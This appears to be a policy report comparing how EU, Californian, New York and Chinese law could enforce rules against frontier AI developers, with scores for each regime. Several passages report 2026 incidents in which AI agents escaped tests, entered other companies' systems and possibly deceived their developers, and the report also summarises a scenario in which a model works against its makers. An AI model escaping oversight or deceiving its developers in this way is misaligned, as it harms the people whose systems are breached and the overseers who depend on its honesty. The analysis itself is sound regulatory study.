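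The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it may have looked into the complaint privately. The maximum penalty of $1 million alone would hardly justify a long technical dispute. A lawsuit could still be worthwhile because it would establish how courts read these frameworks, and every other large developer would then have to write and follow its own more carefully.

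Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted quickly against a frontier developer under other laws. In January 2026, he opened an investigation into xAI after its Grok chatbot produced sexual images of real people without their consent, and two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. That case involved visible harm and identifiable victims, while a missing safeguard against deceptive behaviour is much harder to explain to a judge and may not have harmed anyone.

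Probably not all of the break-ins were reportable. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no company has reported damage close to $1 billion, so only the part of California's definition about models that deceive their developers could apply.

The Hugging Face case comes closest. The UN panel's brief on it warns about agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. If OpenAI's agent misled OpenAI to get out, the state could argue that OpenAI had to report it. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI was apparently not testing for deception. OpenAI could reply that the agent attacked another company's systems without deceiving its developer.

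The case for requiring Google to report looks weaker. Google said its model believed the companies' systems were within the scope of the test, which sounds more like a mistake than deception. If that account is right, California's law would not require a report, even though the model had entered three companies' systems without permission.

The public can't tell whether any of the laboratories filed a confidential report. A total of zero for 2026 in California's first annual summary would mean that none of the year's best-known failures of control had counted as a critical safety incident.

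### New York before the law takes effect

New York could not penalise anyone under the RAISE Act in 2026, but by December it had begun to build an enforcement system. DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, had its first full-time employee, and the Attorney General's AI unit and whistleblower portal were in place.

DIGIT will have a lot to do quickly once the law takes effect. It can probably borrow lawyers and cybersecurity examiners from the rest of the department, which has supervised banks' computer security for years. But bank examiners may not know how to judge whether a laboratory's test for deceptive behaviour is sound.

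New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, so it could be the first American authority to learn of the next break-in. But New York and California define incidents in the same way, so an event like Google's might go unreported in both states.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had 145 employees in six teams at the end of July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Only some of them work on frontier models. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38.

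Other figures differ slightly. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply in June that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The two unit counts probably cover mostly the same people on different dates, so adding them would count people twice.

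| Body | Known size | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety team | 38 in July 2026 | Assessing and testing advanced models |
| AI Office, regulation and compliance team | 34 in July 2026 | Applying the Act's rules |
| Scientific Panel | 60 outside experts | Advice and alerts |
| DIGIT, New York | One full-time hire announced | Disclosure statements, incident reports and rules |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Number working on SB 53 not known | Incident reports; lawsuits |

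Thirty-eight people is a small team for this job. In the autumn the AI Office had to read replies from more than 30 companies, study the break-ins and prepare for possible proceedings against two of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Lawyers rather than the safety team can deal with the copyright replies. But a full evaluation of one frontier model could occupy many of the team's technical staff for weeks, and the laboratories keep releasing new models.

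Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, starting with areas such as cyber risk, and predicted that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". The AI Office has partly followed this advice. It asked the leading developers its hardest questions, but also opened a much wider inquiry into copyright.

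The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's enforcement work, enough to increase its total staff by about a quarter. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and new recruits will need time to learn the work. Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator, told Soares that the Office also needed political backing from the Commission to act immediately.

The staff are few but seem well qualified. According to Virkkunen, most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits an investigation of break-ins. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model in the spring. That offer was voluntary, but since August the Commission has been able to demand access.

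The Scientific Panel fills some of the remaining gaps. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, and biosecurity researchers such as Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. Most members work in universities and serve for two years alongside their other jobs, so they can't replace full-time inspectors. Some of the members with the most practical experience have ties to the industry. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, helped found Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for laboratories including OpenAI. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, but it may have to choose between an evaluator with no connection to a laboratory and one who already knows how to test that laboratory's models.

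State offices in California and New York have far less of this expertise. They also need less of it for routine work, because neither state has the power to test a model. The shortage would become serious in a lawsuit, where the Attorney General might have to hire outside experts to prove that a company ignored its framework's promise to assess dangerous abilities properly. Many of those experts earn their living from the AI labs.

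### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to how quickly the Commission might act. It began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission imposed the first fine under it more than two years later, on X (formerly Twitter).

| Step | Digital Services Act, case against X | AI Act, by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
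| First request for information | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | Reportedly in preparation |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 (€120 million) | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests after 22 days, compared with 48 under the earlier law. It then fell slightly behind the earlier pace. Proceedings against X had begun after 115 days, but the AI Office had not opened any under the AI Act by the equivalent date, 25 November. If the rest of the process took as long as it did for X, the first fine under the AI Act would come in November 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have replaced the models that broke out in 2026 several times over.

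Two things suggest a faster result. The AI Office had already had a year of informal contact with providers when it gained the power to fine them in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also answered more quickly than some companies did under the earlier Digital Services Act. In March 2024, the Commission asked Microsoft about risks from the generative AI features in Bing. Two months later it still lacked some of the information and issued a binding demand with a deadline of 27 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic replied about the break-ins within about two months of the first news of the requests.

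The Commission fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data, all fairly easy to observe from outside. It left the harder questions about illegal content and disinformation for later. If it follows the same pattern with AI, its first fine may well concern a missing summary of training data, and a decision on loss of control could take much longer.

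Pressure from the US government could also slow the Commission. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine suggests that the Commission will sometimes risk retaliation, but each further case against an American company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, gives the US government another reason to retaliate.

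The Commission has moved much faster when it wanted a change in behaviour more than a fine. In April 2024, it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them two days later. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made the company's promise to withdraw the programme binding. A laboratory might agree just as quickly to keep agents off the internet during dangerous tests, a safeguard that Pandit suggested to Soares. The Commission would find it much easier to obtain that promise than to check inside a US data centre that the laboratory was keeping it.

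## Court challenges and federal pre-emption

A federal court or Congress can stop California and New York from enforcing their laws on frontier developers, but the president can't do so by executive order. Neither Congress nor the courts appear to have blocked enforcement by the end of November 2026, and nobody seems to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In the EU, a developer can ask the courts to annul a Commission decision, but it normally has to obey the decision while the case is pending. Chinese companies can also take regulators to court, although the large ones seem to avoid it.

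### What the December 2025 order does

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is known as pre-emption. Federal law here means treaties, acts of Congress and the regulations that Congress has authorised. An executive order mainly directs federal departments. It can't cancel a state statute unless Congress has given the president that power, which it hasn't done for AI.

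Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore relies on lawsuits and money. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal agencies these tasks:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
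- Other departments must consider whether they can limit grants to states that have no such law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

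The agreement not to enforce is the most direct threat to the powers of the two Attorneys General. SB 53 could remain law in California and still be unenforceable for as long as the grant lasted. But the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and a department generally needs authority from Congress to add one. The order connects broadband to AI on the grounds that fragmented state rules threaten applications that need fast networks. That connection seems weak for SB 53, because a report on biological-weapons tests is unlikely to slow the laying of cable in rural California.

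The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have little power to override SB 53 or RAISE. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC couldn't override state internet rules in a field it had no authority to regulate, and Congress has never clearly given it authority over the training of AI models. The FTC's task has little bearing on SB 53 or RAISE, because neither law dictates the content of a model's answers.

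States were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois has since joined California and New York with its own frontier law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with theirs. In November, New York's DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers, EconoTimes reported. Senator Brian Schatz and five other Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to his office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, but Trump could veto it.

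### The argument about compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make a company speak. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. SB 53 and RAISE are obvious candidates because they consist mostly of disclosure duties.

Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to publish plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, and much stricter when the state requires it to express an opinion. An AI developer would argue that its safety framework is full of opinions, such as how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would support that argument. One concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled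 hate speech and disinformation. The other concerned a requirement to assess how online services might harm children and to give the state the assessment on request. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state would have kept the child-safety assessments confidential.

California could reply that those laws pushed companies to judge other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects its model's weights or tests whether the model could help with weapons, which are closer to facts about a product. SB 53 also lets the company decide what its framework promises, and requires summaries only of risk assessments the company has made. That freedom lets companies comply by making weak promises, but it also makes the law easier to defend in court.

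xAI's pending lawsuit over a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, will test part of this argument. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state argues that transparency serves "an important governmental interest". If xAI wins, other developers will have a much better reason to challenge SB 53, although a ruling about trade secrets in training data wouldn't necessarily apply to safety plans.

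California's law requiring social media platforms to display mental health warnings raises a harder speech problem than SB 53, its frontier AI law. SB 53 prescribes the topics a company must cover but lets the company choose the words. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects to the warning law and says the state can't force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece".

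The incident-reporting requirements are probably the part of both laws safest from a court challenge, because governments have long required similar reports from airlines, drug companies and carmakers. A court could also strike down the duty to publish frameworks and leave incident reporting in place.

### The argument about interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and the Supreme Court reads this as a limit on what a state can do alone. A state law may not favour local companies over those from elsewhere, or burden interstate trade far more than its local benefits justify. In his order, Trump complains that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders.

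The states' best reply is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling meat from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the farms were in other states, and producers said they would have to change how they raised pigs for the whole country. The court rejected the idea that large effects in other states nearly always make a state law invalid. SB 53 seems easier to defend on this point because it treats companies from every state alike, and most of the leading laboratories it covers have their headquarters in California.

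New York's law has a territorial limit, which gives the state a further defence. SB 53 has no such limit. If California tried to penalise a company that trained a model in Texas and had no staff, servers or users in California, the company would have a strong case. A court would probably exempt the company rather than strike down the whole law.

The speech argument therefore looks more dangerous to the states than the commerce argument. A laboratory could also make it more easily than the Justice Department could, because the right to free speech belongs to the laboratory. Instead of suing first, the laboratory could wait for the state's Attorney General to seek a penalty and then raise the argument as a defence.

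Filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend either law. A laboratory would have to win a preliminary injunction by showing, among other things, that it was likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Few laboratories have much reason to try, because the penalties are $1 million and the duties mostly match what they already did voluntarily.

### The House bills

Congress could override the state laws far more reliably than the executive branch could. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later proposals have been narrower and have offered federal rules in exchange for pre-emption.

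In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its pre-emption clause covered laws that specifically regulate the development of models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

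The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The meaning of "new" could be disputed. California might argue that SB 53's duties weren't new because they were already in force when Congress acted. A developer would cite the sponsors' summary and the full text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. The full text says that no state may "adopt or enforce" such a law. The developer's reading fits the bill's purpose better and might even end a penalty case that California had already begun. Congress could easily clarify the wording before a vote.

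The bill would pre-empt the states' own rules but let their Attorneys General enforce stronger federal ones. Any who opted in could sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. A laboratory that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe $90 million, whereas it is unclear whether the maximum under SB 53 is more than $1 million. In cases about independent assessments, the Attorneys General could also seek injunctions. They would have to notify the US Attorney General, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or pause theirs. The federal government could therefore displace a state's case it disliked by suing over the same violations and settling for a small sum.

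The federal definition of a critical safety incident is broader too. It includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered several of the 2026 break-ins that the state laws seem not to cover. A licensed outside organisation would have to continuously assess any developer that, over the preceding three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

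The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No regulator in California or New York can do this. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days without warning the company. The company could demand a hearing, but until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that the act itself was unconstitutional. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

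This section would bind only federal officials. The emergency "kill switch" that California's governor recommended in November doesn't clearly fall into any of the three pre-empted areas, so it might survive. The recommendation to make independent testing mandatory would almost certainly be pre-empted.

### The Anthropic draft and the Senate proposals

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would also pre-empt the three state frontier laws, but it would make a dangerous model much harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would not defer to the department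 or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's draft bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could block both California's planned kill switch and an injunction under the state's consumer-protection law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't direct the judge to consider the harm from leaving a model in use.

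There is a reasonable case for involving a judge first, because an official with the power to shut down a model could use it to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic's own conflict with the executive branch shaped the draft. But the FRONTIER Act addresses that danger with written findings, short time limits and later court review, and still lets officials stop a model the same day. Whether court review comes before or after the shutdown matters a great deal when a model is already helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

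A September draft by Senate negotiators would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Senate talks were the most likely route to a law in 2026, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the two sides disagreed about how far to go.

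In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine for refusing would be at least $100,000 a day, and ten days of the minimum fine would equal California's maximum for one violation. In September, Warner and Schatz introduced a bill that combined a safety board with daily penalties. In an interview for Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026), Schatz said Congress needed to act before something "horrifying" happened.

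None of these proposals appears to have passed either chamber by the end of November:

| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Three-year pre-emption of state laws on model development | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Pre-emption in three areas; states may enforce the federal rules | Introduced and sent to House committees on 23 July |
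| Secure A.I. Development Act (July) | Federal testing before release; daily fines | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Federal power to block models; state AI laws overridden | No agreed bill known |
| Schatz–Warner bill (September) | Safety board and daily penalties | Not enacted |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Pre-emption, including of state orders to suspend a model | Not introduced; Anthropic revising it |

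Supporters of pre-emption argue that different rules in 50 states would be expensive and confusing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary published by the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, makes this case. The argument is stronger for small companies than for frontier developers, which can afford lawyers and face nearly identical laws in California and New York. It would be stronger if California required independent tests that another state's rules contradicted.

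Safety groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Whether pre-emption would weaken enforcement depends on the federal standards that replace state law. The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more power over the leading laboratories than SB 53 and RAISE do now, provided the federal government was willing to use it.

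### Federal rules that can replace state incident reports

SB 53 and RAISE let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state rule, even without federal pre-emption. Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, California's Office of Emergency Services designates which federal laws, regulations or guidance documents qualify.

A company that chose this option would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. The states also decide whether a federal rule is good enough. If the FCC adopted a very weak standard, California could refuse to designate it, and the FCC would have to show in court that its standard pre-empted the state's.

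### Review by the EU's courts

A developer that objects to a Commission decision under the AI Act has two months, plus a ten-day extension for distance, to ask the General Court to annul it. The General Court is the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. The losing party can appeal to the higher court on points of law.

An AI developer can challenge the European Commission's acts in the EU courts only if they have binding legal effects. Since a 1981 case brought by IBM, companies have had to wait for a final decision before contesting the Commission's preliminary findings. A court would probably agree to review a "request" to restrict a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring it.

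Challenging a Commission decision in court doesn't suspend it. The company must apply separately for a suspension and show that its case is plausible, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because the company can claim compensation later. If the company is challenging a fine, it can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying before the case ends.

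A demand for a model's weights would be easier to suspend than a fine, since a court can't reverse a leak. But Amazon's case under the Digital Services Act shows that a risk of irreparable harm may not be enough. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. Six months later a higher court lifted the suspension. It accepted that publication might cause irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law.

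The main case can take years. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the final judgment came in 2024. The court can rule faster when a company asks for an expedited procedure. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost its challenge to its status under the Digital Markets Act in about eight months. Even eight months is a long time for a frontier model, so the decision on suspension may matter more than the final judgment.

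Of the Commission's powers, its new interim measures are the most open to legal challenge, because no article of the AI Act clearly creates them for models. A developer ordered to take a model off the market could cite a September 2025 General Court judgment on a similar problem. Meta and TikTok had challenged the fees they paid for supervision under the Digital Services Act, and the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

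### American trade pressure

The US government can't suspend a Commission decision, but it can retaliate against the EU for enforcement. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

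This pressure has probably delayed some decisions. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google during tariff negotiations, but the Commission imposed it within days. Its April 2025 fines under the Digital Markets Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, were far below the legal maximum of 10 per cent of turnover. The Commission may have kept them low to avoid a trade dispute, or because the infringements were recent and the law was new.

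Trade threats haven't stopped the AI Office from sending American laboratories formal requests for information. These requests place little burden on a company, though, and a large fine or a market withdrawal would be a much more serious test of whether the Commission will resist pressure. The Commission has wide discretion over when to open a case and how much to fine, so it could give in without saying so. A court can annul a bad decision, but it is far less able to force the Commission to act.

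### Challenging a regulator in China

A Chinese company can demand a hearing before it receives a large fine or an order to suspend business. Once penalized, it has 60 days to ask for an administrative review and usually six months to sue. The penalty normally stays in force during a review or lawsuit. The central CAC would normally review its own decisions. It is also listed among the Communist Party's central bodies, which Chinese courts don't supervise, so a judge might be reluctant to rule against it.

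Chinese courts hear hundreds of thousands of cases against government bodies each year, many of them about land, housing and workplace injuries. Large technology companies seem to avoid bringing such cases. Didi publicly accepted its 2022 fine on the day the CAC announced it, and Alibaba accepted a larger competition fine in 2021. No leading AI developer is known to have sued the CAC over a filing.

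A developer whose chatbot was stuck in testing would also have little to challenge. The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but the tougher procedure for generative AI has no published deadline. The company could argue that officials had failed to do their duty, but it would then have to submit its next model to the same office.

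## How scenarios rate enforcement, and how the ratings compare with the law

Governments and researchers use written scenarios to think about how AI might develop over the next few years. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for readers to test a plan against it, and is usually not a forecast. If a scenario includes a dangerous model, the writers have to decide what a government can do about the laboratory that built it, and that decision often determines how the scenario ends.

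### How enforcement becomes a setting

One common way to build scenarios is morphological analysis. Researchers list the uncertain factors, called dimensions, and give each one a few possible conditions. Enforcement, for example, might be "weak", "moderate" or "strong". A scenario combines one condition from each dimension. Researchers compare the conditions in pairs and discard combinations that contradict each other, such as a worldwide halt to AI development alongside very fast progress.

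In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a scenario model with 14 dimensions and 47 conditions, and asked experts to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would matter. The model allows 15,116,544 combinations, but none of its dimensions measures what a national regulator can do to a company. The closest is "international governance", which is weak if countries cooperate no more than they do today, moderate if they agree on norms and a framework of safety standards, and strong if they set up something like nuclear inspections. "AI safety governance" measures how well companies coordinate with each other, so a country could pass a very strict law without changing the condition in either dimension.

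The model also covers state power outside its governance settings. In one condition of "race dynamics", companies grow into "semi-sovereign entities" that no government can reach. In another, governments control research and use the top companies as an arm of military power. Both conditions describe whether a state can make a laboratory obey.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has used a similar method twice. The first edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, took five uncertainties with two extremes each, cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 plausible ones, and used an expert vote to choose the final five. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It has no axis for enforcement, partly because the scenarios deliberately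 leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them.

Other writers tell a story instead of using settings. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In a story like theirs, enforcement is an event, such as a president closing a laboratory. An event is easier to check against the law than a score is, because it has a date, an actor and sometimes a statute.

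### What the authors let governments do

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American laboratory, OpenBrain, whose models gradually take over its research. Ordinary regulation hardly features. Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support. The government gets most of its influence through a defence contract, which it uses to require security clearances. After a leak reveals evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, the government expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. The committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and in one ending it votes 6–4 to do so, with disastrous results.

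In the other ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, to effectively shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this apparently very strong enforcement is legally and politically possible only because the companies' leaders cooperate. The leaders don't sue, they accept token payments, and they get positions in the merged project. Without their consent, according to an earlier note, the same step would be a "huge political and legal nightmare".

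Foreign regulators in the story know very little. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes this to mean only external deployment, so the institute never sees the company's best models. The EU is equally uninformed because OpenBrain hasn't deployed those models there. This part of the story is still realistic, since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside a laboratory.

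GO-Science is much vaguer about authority. In two of its 2026 scenarios, the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to control the leading companies, but GO-Science doesn't name any of them. The two scenarios otherwise have little in common politically, with scores of 5 and 1 for global cooperation. In a third, "Take-Off", the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best models, and China has nationalised its AI sector. GO-Science doesn't explain what law allowed the American merger.

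*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, focuses more on why regulators might not use the powers they have. In an ending called "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies hold roughly 85 per cent of the market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to tighten its data rules, the companies warn that they may leave, and the EU weakens the rules. The companies then use the same threat against American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Fines and restrictions fail because too much of the economy depends on the companies.

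In "Decentralised Mayhem", an ending in the same set, governments act decisively but late. After a wave of AI-assisted hacking, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York use. By then people have downloaded dangerous models, and nobody can take them back.

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, makes the most ambitious assumptions. The group presents it as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, treats a joint regulatory regime with China as essential to the plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance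 State*, data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* adds that the plan would also need chip tracking, controls on training runs, audit rights and treaty enforcement.

None of the four laws gives a regulator most of these powers, and the scenario doesn't claim that they do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government adopts the recommended policies. That is a fair way to write a plan, but the result isn't evidence that governments could carry it out.

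### Scoring the four laws

The comparison below is this report's own, not taken from the scenario works. A score of 2 means a clear and fairly broad power, 1 means a partial, indirect or legally doubtful power, and 0 means little or no power. "Speed" covers both how soon the regulator learns of a problem and how soon it can change what the company does. The scores cover only the laws themselves and exclude any help state Attorneys General might get from consumer-protection law.

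| Criterion | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | China's Interim Measures and filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach before release | 1: the Commission's view, which lawyers dispute | 2: duties cover internal use | 1: same duties, but only with a link to New York | 1: tests before launch, but no duties for in-house models |
| Compelled information | 2: formal requests, with fines for refusal | 1: fixed reports only | 1: fixed reports, which DIGIT can extend by rule | 2: providers must explain their data and algorithms |
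| Model access | 2: can include the weights | 0: none | 0: none | 1: officials test the chatbot; deeper access is unclear |
| Power to restrict | 1: can request withdrawal; doubtful power to block a first release | 0: none | 0: none over a dangerous model | 2: can hold back or suspend a public service |
| Penalty relative to revenue | 2: up to 3% of turnover | 0: $1 million per violation | 0: at most $3 million per violation | 1: up to 5% of turnover, but only over personal data |
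| Speed | 1: quick questions, slow decisions | 0: usually 15 days to report, then a lawsuit | 1: 72 hours to report, then a lawsuit | 2: can quickly take a public service offline |
| Use so far | 1: requests for information | 0: no known lawsuit | 0: not yet in effect | 2: over 1,200 services filed |
| **Total out of 14** | **10** | **3** | **3** | **11** |

Several of these scores are debatable. SB 53 is a light law, but it gets the only 2 for reach because that criterion covers only whether a company has duties before release. California clearly requires a large frontier developer to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them. Other rows cover what the state can do with the reports.

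The AI Act could arguably get a 2 for restriction, since Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model without completing an evaluation. It scores lower because the Commission depends heavily on the company to comply and has a weak legal basis for keeping a model off the market before its first release.

China's score of 2 for use is the most generous in the table. Officials apply the filing procedure to leading public chatbots, but they mainly check the chatbots' output.

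If the table included other state law, California and New York would each gain a point for restriction, because their Attorneys General could at least ask a court for an injunction. They might each gain another for information, through subpoenas. With both points, each state would total 5, still only half the EU's score.

### What a single value hides

A scenario writer who wanted one word for each law might call a total of 0 to 4 "weak", 5 to 9 "moderate" and 10 to 14 "strong". The EU and China would then be "strong", and California and New York "weak". These labels aren't absurd as a first impression, but very small changes could remove both "strong" ratings.

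If the EU's courts decided that the AI Act doesn't apply before release, the EU's score for reach would drop to 0 and its total to 9, which is "moderate". If the ratings covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, China's score for use would be 0 and its total would also fall to 9, because no published case shows officials using their powers against a leading developer over any of these.

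The EU's total also mixes powers the Commission has used with powers it hasn't. Model access, restriction and penalties contribute 5 of its 10 points, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced using any of them. Someone writing about 2026 should probably count only the powers regulators were using. For a scenario set in 2029, it would be reasonable to count the others too, if the author also assumed enough staff to use them.

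Seven criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, allow 3⁷ = 2,187 different profiles, and 393 of them add up to exactly 7. One law with that total might score 1 on every criterion. Another might score 2 on reach, information and access, 1 on speed and 0 on the rest, so its regulator could find out almost everything about a dangerous model but do nothing about it. Both laws would be rated "moderate", but a scenario about a bioweapons model should end very differently under each.

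Another flaw in adding up scores is that a high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another. To stop a dangerous model, a regulator must learn of the danger, confirm it and then act, so heavy fines help little if nobody outside the laboratory knows what happened.

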